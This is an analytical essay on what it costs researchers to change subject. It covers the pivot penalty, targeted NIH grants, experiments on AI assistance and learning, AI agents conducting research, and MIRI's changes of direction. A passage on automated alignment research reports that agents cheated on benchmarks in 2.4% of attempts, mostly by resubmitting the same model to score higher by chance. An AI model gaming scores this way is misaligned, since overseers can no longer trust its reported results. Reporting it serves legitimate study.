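### Scientists drawn into a subject

Covid-19 drew researchers from nearly every field to a new subject. Hill and colleagues identified about 95,500 Covid-19 papers from 2020. These were too recent to have many citations, so the team used journal quality as the outcome, measured by how often a journal's papers had become hits between 2000 and 2019.

Covid papers appeared in better journals than other papers by researchers who had moved equally far from their earlier work. Nature Asia, summarising the study, attributes this advantage to the demand for information. But Covid researchers had moved unusually far, and researchers who moved further tended to publish in worse journals, which cancelled most of the advantage.

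Larger pivots were associated with lower journal quality in 59.5% of fields for Covid papers, compared with 89.5% for other papers that year. Some of the difference is probably noise, since many fields produced few Covid papers. Editors may also have cared less about a researcher's background when everyone was new to the subject.

The premium makes it harder to judge a researcher who has switched agendas by the reception of their new work. When an agenda has just become popular, almost everything published on it gets attention, including work by people who aren't especially good at it. A researcher could therefore seem to have transferred successfully only because the audience grew. Comparing them with a newcomer avoids this problem, because the newcomer benefits from the same audience.

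### What failed to remove the penalty

Covid teams had about 1.5 more people than usual and included more new collaborators, which might have helped researchers cope with an unfamiliar subject. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors did publish higher-impact work, but impact still fell with pivot size for both. It also fell with pivot size for papers that acknowledged a grant, although funded researchers tended to make smaller pivots.

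Funding a team can still be worthwhile if collaborators raise the impact of a high-pivot paper enough to offset the impact lost by pivoting, even though they would have helped a low-pivot paper too. A funder can't tell from the data how much of this benefit to expect, because good researchers find collaborators more easily.

Early-career researchers also face the penalty, and the evidence on whether theirs is smaller is mixed. Across researchers, the penalty for a complete pivot was 6.4 percentage points at the start of a career and grew by about 0.1 points a year. Hill and colleagues call this increase small. Over twenty years it adds up to 2.1 points, about a third of the initial penalty.

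In the within-person results, by contrast, the penalty was larger for researchers earlier in their careers. Among researchers with the same recent publication rate, it was 5.0 points for those one to three years into their careers, 3.7 for those with four to nine years and 3.1 for those with ten or more. These differences could be due to chance, but the results give funders no good reason to assume that junior researchers change subject more easily.

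The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, published an evaluation of a manuscript version of the study, Hill, Yin and colleagues' *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2025). Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, quote the evaluator's praise for the data and the breadth of the result. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) lists the evaluator's concerns: neglected benefits of pivoting, the timing of rewards, changing preferences among journals, and the use of journals instead of fields to measure pivots.

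The published supplement addresses some alternative explanations for the penalty fairly well. The penalty remains when Hill and colleagues classify references by 154 fields instead of by journal. It is also similar whether they count citations over two, five or ten years, so slow recognition could explain it only if recognition took more than a decade. Changing journal preferences are harder to rule out.

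I think the concern about benefits is the most important one for funders. A high-pivot paper might introduce an idea that specialists then develop in much better papers, which would get most of the citations. It might also be the only paper on a neglected problem. A low chance of a hit therefore doesn't mean that a move was a mistake, and the early Covid researchers could reasonably say this about their own moves.

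### What it costs to make scientists move

Hill and colleagues studied what happens after scientists change subject. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get them to change. He used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where scientists usually propose their own topics but can also answer calls for research on a specific topic, such as paediatric brain tumours. A typical call in the study had $2–3 million set aside.

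Myers paired about 140,000 scientists with these calls. For each of the 20 million pairs, he measured how similar the call was to the scientist's publications and recorded whether the scientist applied. A scientist should apply when the expected gain outweighs the effort of taking up the topic, and less similar topics take more effort. Comparing the effects of similarity and money on applications therefore gives an exchange rate between them.

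Larger sums attract more competitors, which makes a call less attractive than its budget suggests. Myers used how well each call suited other scientists to predict how many rivals a scientist would expect. Allowing for competition nearly doubled the estimated effect of money in most of the checks in Myers's online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity still raised the chance of applying three to six times as much as an increase of one standard deviation in money.

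Scientists very rarely applied for anything far from their own work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), similarity in the top percentile had about 100 times the effect on whether they applied as similarity at the 80th percentile.

Getting a scientist to move one standard deviation further from their current work takes about four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of a working paper by Myers, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Myers gives the example of a team that had tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be a similar next project. A vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be one standard deviation further away, though most people outside virology would hardly consider it a change of subject.

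In an article for the London School of Economics, Myers estimates that getting a scientist to change direction by 30% would cost roughly $4 million, more than any common NIH grant provides. He also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget constraints. The winners published more, and their work was closer to the topic of the call, but both differences disappeared after four to five years.

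Targeted grants may still be worthwhile. Myers found that the scientists who pursue them are more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost. He had been more cautious in the working paper, describing the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research as quite similar. Awards from targeted calls were only about 9% larger in their first year than comparable open ones. The NIH was mostly attracting scientists already close to the topic, which is much cheaper than persuading those further away.

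These prices are probably higher than what AI safety researchers would need to change subject. The scientists in the study could always apply for an ordinary grant to continue their existing work, so a call for proposals had to offer something better. If a safety funder stops supporting an agenda, its researchers lose that option and should need less money to switch. A biomedical laboratory may also have to replace equipment that costs over $100,000 apiece, while a theorist needs very little equipment. And some safety researchers will move without extra pay if they change their minds about which risks are real, which the study didn't examine.

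The fading effect could be a bigger worry for funders who issue targeted calls for alignment research. If recipients return to their old topics when the grant ends, the funder has paid for some papers but built no lasting capacity. Myers notes that he knows of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. Grants nearly always pay for research output, so a scientist has to learn the new subject while producing papers on it.

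### Why projects change direction

Surveys of publications give little evidence of why researchers change subject. In *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers for the Research on Research Institute and found that projects often change direction between the grant and the publication. Nearly all mentioned chance discoveries, and several mentioned failures that proved useful. Some had seen institutions redeploy malaria researchers to Covid at short notice.

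Funding mattered to the scientists mainly because it gave them freedom. Many of those who had changed direction said that their funder had given them a kind of protected space. One compared some funders to trains, which only go to the planned destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. Collaborators were another common reason for changing direction, since they brought new data and expertise.

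Coburn recommends flexible grants, tolerance of failure and more stable careers. She also suggests an experiment in which some researchers receive ordinary grants and others may follow their results in any direction. Twenty-one interviews are too few to show how common each reason is, and people who changed direction successfully are likely to describe the change favourably. Still, if researchers usually change subject because of colleagues and unexpected results, the interviews suggest why a targeted funding call can be an expensive way to move them.

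The other large studies of switching agree only partly. Briefly's *What's the best way to change research fields?* summarises a 2025 study of 1.4 million scientists. Those who switched topics received fewer citations at every career stage than those who stayed. They also published fewer papers than those who stayed early in their careers, but more later on. The study also linked switching to more novel ideas. These are correlations between groups of people, so the late-career result may only mean that scientists with large laboratories have the resources to start new projects.

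A study by Tao Jia and colleagues was more encouraging. Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields* presents the findings as reassurance for early-career researchers considering a new direction. Jia criticises research that compares different groups of scientists to find out what makes a career successful, for much the same reason that Hill and colleagues made their comparisons within individual scientists.

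Some evidence also suggests that people can learn to change subject. Mattsson and Shibayama, in work described by the University of Tokyo, found that scientists who explored a topic by trial and error while preparing for it developed creative skills that weren't tied to the topic. The benefits lasted for more than ten years after they switched. This gives some support to Karnofsky's idea of aptitudes, although the scientists who explored may already have been more creative.

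### How far this carries to AI safety

The penalty for changing subject appears in most fields, in patents, within individual careers and under several measures of impact, so it probably exists in AI safety too. The size of the penalty is much less certain.

If Jones is right about depth, the penalty for changing subject may be smaller in a field as young as AI safety, unless the move requires learning an older field such as machine learning or law. The field's youth helps most clearly when researchers move into areas where nobody has much experience, such as verifying an agreement about AI.

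Pivots would also be harder to measure in AI safety. The database behind the study includes journals, conference papers, books and preprints, but much of the work in agent foundations has appeared on forums, so almost all of a theorist's output could be missing. Databases also treat each year's conference proceedings as a separate journal. Someone who cited ten papers from one year's meeting of a machine learning conference and ten from the next would appear to have switched from citing one journal to citing another.

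Hill and colleagues suspect that this distorts their results for computing. Distributed computing, computer hardware and a miscellaneous computing category are the three largest of the ten fields without the usual penalty, though the bigger computer science fields do show it. I would still trust a pivot size less for a machine learning researcher than for a biologist.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of how much research improves safety. A benchmark can collect thousands of citations without making any AI system safer, while a method for checking what a computing cluster has been used for might matter a great deal to a few inspectors and get almost none. There is no obvious reason to expect this error to favour people who stay in a subject or people who move. The patent results help a little, since they show that the penalty for changing subject extends to commercial value, though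 that isn't a measure of safety either.

Taken at face value, the figures for a change of broad field imply a transfer of between 0.6 and 0.86. In the earlier example with a 40% chance of a shift, both figures are above the specialist's threshold of 0.5, but the lower one is below the threshold of 0.75 that applies with a year of retraining. Applying both the penalty and the year of retraining may count the same loss twice, though, because people learn a new subject partly by writing weak early papers.

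These results don't show whether a funder should prefer a researcher who changes fields to someone starting a research career. The study includes only researchers with at least five works, so it leaves out most beginners. High-pivot papers have a lower hit rate than the average paper in their field, but most of the papers in that average come from established researchers. New graduates' first papers might have an even lower hit rate.

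The pivot penalty is also mainly a penalty on the first papers after a move. In the toy example, if the author wrote three papers like the old one in the three years before the move, the first paper on the new subject has a pivot size of 0.9, the second 0.60 and the third 0.39, even though all three are on the same subject. Once the old papers are more than three years old, the pivot size falls to 0. The author then counts as someone who hasn't changed subject, so the pivot penalty no longer includes any lasting handicap from the move.

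Hill and colleagues do not settle how such longer-run moves turn out. This matters because a researcher who recovers after two poor papers is much more worth supporting than one who never recovers, particularly if the new agenda stays important for a decade.

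## Experiments on whether AI assistance makes it easier to change field

A theorist who moves to empirical work can now ask an AI model to write the code. If AI tools supply enough of what newcomers lack, newcomers might avoid much of the retraining and some of the weak early papers. This could happen because people can do unfamiliar work while they have AI help, which researchers call assisted performance, or because they learn the work by doing it with help and can later do it alone. Experiments test assisted performance by comparing people with and without the tool, and they test learning by taking the tool away and then testing both groups.

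In an early experiment, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked software developers to write a web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, finished 55.8% faster than those without it. The paper, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, suggested that such tools could help people move into software careers, but its participants were already developers doing familiar work.

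### Doing unfamiliar work with help

A trial from spring 2024 came closer to testing a change of field. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomly assigned 986 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to learn to use either ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, for technical problems, or Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. More than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics. Each had 90 minutes for each of two data science tasks, picked at random from three. GPT-4 could not solve any of the tasks without human input. Another 44 people, all data scientists at the company, did the tasks without AI. The table shows how far each group of consultants fell short of the data scientists on average, in percentage points.

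| Task | Web resources only | With GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 |

With GPT-4, the consultants did about as well as the data scientists at coding, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. They stayed well behind on prediction, which required building a model of football results and judging whether it was reliable enough to base investments on. With GPT-4, consultants who could already code came within five points of the data scientists on both coding and statistics.

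Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to comparing newcomers with specialists, but it favours the consultants because the data scientists worked without AI. An employer today would compare a consultant who uses AI with a data scientist who also uses it. About half of the 986 consultants also dropped out before finishing two tasks. Dropout was similar in both groups, so it probably didn't cause the difference between them, but the 487 who finished may have been unusually keen.

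The benefit was much harder to find in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

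The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Experts and skilled forecasters had overestimated the success rates of both groups, predicting 27% with AI and 12% without.

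Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate handicap and a large benefit. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). AI users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Across the procedures, completion rates were higher with AI at 21 of the 22 steps that the study monitored.

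Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach some laboratory skills better than text does. Most moves between safety agendas involve no laboratory work, but someone who moves into the hardware side of technical AI governance might also have difficulty learning hands-on skills from text.

The laboratory trial casts doubt on whether AI reliably improves people's performance on unfamiliar work while they use it, at least with mid-2025 models. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation (2026)* treats reliable improvement in assisted performance as settled in randomised settings.

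### Learning the work

The consultants did much better work with GPT-4 but don't seem to have learned more from using it. After the tasks, everyone answered technical questions without AI, and the GPT-4 group did no better than the control group. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it. In Fortune (2024), the team described the participants as augmented but not reskilled. The consultants may still have learned something, because the control group had also just spent up to three hours on data science. Consultants who had used GPT-4 were also worse afterwards than the control group at predicting which problems it could solve.

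*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found that programmers who used AI learned less about a new library. The study recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks with Trio. Half had an assistant running GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request, and half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference, or two grade points. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.010). The groups did not differ significantly in time taken on the tasks (p = 0.391), although Shen and Tamkin had expected AI to make people faster.

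Errors probably explain some of the gap in learning. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors and the median AI user only one, and fixing some of those errors required understanding how Trio works. Scores differed most on debugging questions. Results also varied a lot with how people used the assistant.

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
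| Had AI write the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The two people with the highest scores worked much like the four who pasted in code, except that they then asked questions until they understood it. This added less than five minutes, and a retraining programme could easily require it. But the groups were tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. A programme might have trouble enforcing a ban on AI. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work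 without AI used it anyway.

Learning one library in an hour is a very small part of changing research agendas. The participants were paid a flat fee and had no particular need to use Trio again. Shen and Tamkin suspect that coding agents, which need less human involvement than a chat assistant, would reduce learning even further.

Other studies had similar results, though they are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development (2026)*, people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round, perhaps partly because weaker solvers ask more often. *Generative AI & Changing Work (2025)*, a review of how professionals use AI tools, found that many took on new tasks without gaining lasting skills. Some did learn, including developers who came to understand machine learning libraries.

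*When the Scaffold Stays On (2026)* followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users who practised in a style that the study associates with AI tended to improve more slowly, except for those who had reached elite competitions. One explanation is that AI-free qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to supplement their practice and screen out those who use it as a substitute. A safety organisation could use a similar AI-free test to check whether a researcher who has changed field has learned the new work.

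### When AI systems do the research

An AI agent can also take on a whole project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that new data differ from what it has seen. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

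The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with only logistical help from people. This surprised the team's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to run into errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

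The agents seem to have lacked research taste. Their initial ideas resembled those of the original researchers, but they abandoned the ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data, found that none worked and concluded that no method could, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". When AI reviewers criticised their designs, both agents added caveats instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent.

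Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The problem probably isn't peculiar to one model, though, because they repeated one project with another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures.

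Agents do much better when a benchmark can tell them whether an idea worked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, also used Claude Opus 4.8. They gave their automated researchers ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

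(score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it left any benchmark unimproved. Methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities didn't count. The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures, including on benchmarks they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

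Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical safety and could spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had no chance to test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved safety and preserved general ability, a problem that a trial run might have revealed. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it.

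Five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960 in model use, excluding computing power, which was not much less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The saving looks larger in hourly rates, at about $4 for an agent and $150 for a researcher. Still, the $960 paid for many tested methods, compared with one untested idea for the $1,200.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues is more relevant to the value of experience. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. The agents in both sets had read a survey of the literature, so they already knew much of what human researchers had published.

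All of this evidence concerns failures that somebody already knows how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think (2026)* argues that alignment research also includes important fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated research on these tasks could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. Even with clear benchmarks, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

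### What cheap engineering would change

None of these studies follows a safety researcher from one agenda to another, and the longest trial lasted eight weeks. Developers have also since released stronger models than any used in these studies, including Opus 4.8. Newer models would probably improve assisted performance and might show more of the judgement that the agents lacked. There is less reason to expect people to learn more from them, because users would have fewer errors to work through.

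The hopeful reading is that AI assistance makes engineering easy enough for people to use what they already know in a new agenda. In the earlier example with invented skill scores, giving the theorist the engineer's programming skill would raise the theorist's score in empirical work from 4.55 to 6.65, nearly level with the engineer's 6.85. A theorist with a conjecture about when models resist modification could have an agent build a test of it within days. A policy researcher drafting a disclosure rule could check whether developers can game the evaluation the rule relies on. In the consultant trial, the people with the least coding experience gained the most in coding and statistics, as would be expected if this reading is right.

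But newcomers get the same AI tools, so any advantage a researcher brings from another field depends on what AI doesn't supply. The agents needed someone to tell them that their evidence was too thin on the open-ended questions, but human direction made no measurable difference on the problems with benchmarks. Experience from an old agenda should therefore be most useful where nobody has settled what to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best methods. Building a benchmark means turning a vague worry into a precise definition, which agent foundations researchers have a lot of practice doing.

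They would still have to recognise a bad experiment. Someone without experimental training might well have accepted the agent's conclusion that changed data were undetectable, and the consultants' overconfidence in GPT-4 suggests that they might not think to check it. Relying on a tool is also risky because its maker can restrict it. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

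Cheap engineering could also remove the jobs that bring people into a research agenda. A newcomer to empirical work might start by implementing a senior colleague's idea and running the experiments. The colleague gets results, and the newcomer learns which experiments fail and why. If an agent does the same work for $4 an hour, the colleague has less reason to offer the job. *Mentorship, Interrupted (2026)* argues that generative AI is already disrupting Google Summer of Code, which brings newcomers into open-source software, and that mentors matter more as a result.

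Losing these jobs would hurt people who change agenda as well as new graduates. If researchers develop judgement by running experiments that fail, much as the programmers seem to have learned Trio by fixing errors, people who skip that stage may never develop the judgement that agents lack. No experiment has tested this. If it is right, AI could make moving easier for established researchers with good judgement and harder for everyone else. Until now, an employer could also recover some of the cost of teaching a newcomer from the experiments the newcomer ran. If agents run those experiments for less, a funder who wants more people with good judgement may have to pay for the teaching directly.

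## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's changes of direction

Researchers have more say over their own agenda than over their employer's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has changed direction several times, and its leaders have publicly explained most of the changes, so it is probably the best-documented case of an AI safety employer doing this. However, the explanations come from the people who made the decisions, often in posts that also asked for donations or job applications.

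According to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute made its first change of direction, from speeding up such AI to making it safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities interested in extinction risks and clear thinking. It then sold the Singularity Summit, its annual conference, and in 2013 made agent foundations its focus.

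Most of the people who did that work had studied mathematics. MIRI's *Our Team*, an older version of its staff page, lists Scott Garrabrant as having a doctorate in mathematics, Benya Fallenstein as having a bachelor's degree in it, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen as on leave from a doctoral programme in logic. Sam Eisenstat had also studied mathematics, but had worked on deep learning at Google. Nate Soares, the main author of the research agenda, had been a software engineer at Google. One of the group's main results was logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved.

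### From theory to engineering

In 2017 the institute started a second research programme while continuing its work on agent foundations. MIRI (2017) explained that it had been interested since 2015 in running several programmes, and that its view of the strategic landscape had recently changed. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) added that the institute had more money and that the speed of progress in machine learning alarmed many of its staff. He also wrote that only a rather unusual kind of mathematician could previously speed up MIRI's research, but that with the new work, excellent engineers from many backgrounds could too.

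The goal was still what Soares called deconfusion, or learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense, but researchers would now build software to test their intuitions. The most ambitious part of the programme was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains modern neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to reduce error. Soares wanted a method that was as widely applicable but whose workings people could understand. He didn't expect it to match ordinary machine learning in speed or efficiency.

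The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language that suits people who like to reason about programs mathematically. Learning to work in it was much easier for a theorist than learning to train language models would have been. Few machine learning groups use Haskell, so some of the engineering skill was specific to the programme.

MIRI wanted about ten new researchers within two years. It had three when it published *2018 in review* (2019), including Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. According to MIRI (2019), it had eight by December 2019, and a ninth, due to start in February, would bring the research team to 20. The recruits included Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at Google and OpenAI, and Rafe Kennedy, who had worked at a data science start-up. Hires typically came through four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists, and MIRI held eight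 in 2019.

MIRI's entry requirements had changed a lot. Soares wanted programmers as good as Google's best, but they didn't need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience. MIRI had previously wanted recruits whose research taste was extremely close to its own, but Soares now thought MIRI knew the research area well enough to be less strict.

### Why the engineering programme failed

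In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

A shortage of engineers is probably not the explanation, since MIRI had nearly met its hiring target and some of the recruits had strong records. A year earlier, Soares had described a different bottleneck to donors. He said he felt less confused every week, but was disappointed to have spent so long clearing up his own confusions when he had expected exciting results sooner. Good programmers can build an idea quickly once somebody has made it clear enough, but they can't do much about that kind of confusion.

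However, the leaders may have lacked a different skill. They had to turn half-formed theory into projects for a growing team, which a mathematician's training doesn't teach. Many of the staff still had some hope for the theory and thought a better approach to the research might rescue it. When the pandemic sent groups of researchers to live and work together in the countryside, they found that they got feedback faster and changed course more often, so the earlier arrangements may have been slowing them down. But people who have spent three years on a project would probably rather blame the execution than the idea, so the staff's hope is weak evidence.

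MIRI's secrecy makes it very hard for outsiders to settle the question. From 2018 it kept most new results private unless it had a reason to release them. One worry was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares added that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to consider this risk before having an idea. He expected secrecy to make recruitment and fundraising harder and to reduce useful criticism from outside.

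Abram Demski, one of the agent foundations researchers, was more negative about secrecy. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), he thought that the lack of outside feedback slowed secret research significantly, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Secrecy also prevented other groups from trying the same ideas with different people, which would have been the best way to tell a bad theory from bad execution.

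Soares also had a reason for stopping that didn't depend on either. He thought the work was going too slowly given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Someone who expected it fifty years later than he did could have carried on after the same progress. The programme's end is therefore weaker evidence against its ideas than the word "failed" suggests.

Little is known about what the programme produced. The public work that MIRI found most interesting in 2020 was theoretical. Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had developed infra-Bayesianism, a way of reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered. MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative, but the theorists were clearly productive while the institute's main effort was elsewhere.

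### Regrouping and the turn to policy

After MIRI changed course in 2020, some staff left because it was moving away from work that particularly suited them. Others tried to rescue the programme or explored something new. During 2021 and 2022, the institute supported both of its research programmes on a smaller scale. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

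By June 2022, MIRI was also hiring less and had stopped running the workshops, according to its note to would-be researchers, which is preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence*. Its annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. The leaders looked for better plans, debated with other researchers and wrote up their views, which had become very bleak. The writing probably prepared them well for what came next.

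In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its main priorities. It said its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and had gained a little hope that governments might act. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of them expected. Yudkowsky had called in TIME magazine for a worldwide halt to large training runs, and his article was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI or, failing that, an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop later. It thought these efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

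Five years earlier, Soares had written that MIRI's comparative advantage was in research, not outreach. That could change without anyone at MIRI getting better at outreach, because comparative advantage depends on the alternatives. Once the leaders thought their research would come too late, even mediocre outreach would have looked like a better use of their time.

The institute had some experience to draw on, since it had spent years building communities before 2013, and Soares described it in 2018 as much more outreach-oriented than a typical mathematics research group. MIRI was a little like a specialist returning to an old field, although it no longer had its conference.

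MIRI hired new people for most of the new work, which took time. At the end of 2024, a reader complained that the institute's annual update gave hardly any details of what it had done that year. A member of the communications team replied that much of the year's energy had gone into hiring, starting new teams and preparing longer projects. MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024. Not all of this was a cost of changing direction, since some of the projects appeared later, but replacing staff was evidently not a quick way to change agenda.

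### The end of the agent foundations team

The theorists stayed at MIRI for several months after it announced the new strategy. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan Stewart, 2024) reported that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced, they had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time.

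The leadership had considered keeping the team, either by reorienting it towards different work or through fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity handles the money and administration of a group that otherwise runs itself. MIRI already had a similar arrangement with AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Under sponsorship, the theorists would have raised funds that could only go to their own work. The leaders decided that parting ways made the most sense, but the newsletter gives no detailed reasons for rejecting either option.

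Some observers found the decision strange, because a halt to AI development is mainly useful if somebody uses the extra time, and agent foundations research needs time. A MIRI staff member who thought it good on balance that the research existed answered that the leaders didn't have enough hope in it to keep supporting it themselves. That explains why they stopped funding the team, but it doesn't explain as well why they didn't host it under fiscal sponsorship, since other donors would have paid. One argument for a clean break was that the theorists might more easily raise money from people who disliked MIRI's politics.

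Another supporter of the research had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team. The supporter came to think that theorists would be better off setting their own agenda in an organisation devoted to theory than staying in one whose leaders had given up on theory.

But no such organisation was ready. The proposed home was AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It received relatively little, and individuals kept applying for money separately. The group also had no agreed leader or common agenda, though some of those involved thought theorists should follow their own ideas anyway. Funders later put new money into theory, but that did little to help people who needed salaries in the summer of 2024.

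Although Demski kept his research agenda, much of the burden of the institute's change fell on him. He reported that discussions about the team's future took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024, and applying for grants and jobs took up more. A little over a month after losing his job, he still had no funding. He set up a page on Patreon, a site where supporters make regular payments, but one reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of people paying at the highest level to make up a salary.

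Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski to continue roughly what he was doing rather than pivot. Their advice is informative because some of them knew his work well, but it doesn't measure how well his skills would transfer. A theorist who would keep 70% of their productivity in an equally important field should still stay in theory. The advice also doesn't show whether Demski would have been a better hire elsewhere than a newcomer.

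He took the advice and went on studying when an agent can trust a modified version of itself, the subject of *Understanding Trust*, his 2025 paper with Hsia and Rapoport. He had already made a smaller change around the end of 2018, moving from classical decision theory towards learning theory. That changed his approach within agent foundations, and he could do it without finding a new employer.

By May 2026 MIRI's *Team* page did not list Demski, Garrabrant or Benson-Tilsen. It still listed Eisenstat and Fallenstein under research. It isn't clear that either had belonged to the team that left. The newsletter named only Garrabrant, and Fallenstein had helped to start the engineering programme. MIRI doesn't list where former staff work, so the page can't show whether those who left gave up theory. It does show that MIRI kept at least two people with a background in agent foundations.

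### Whether theory could help with safety standards

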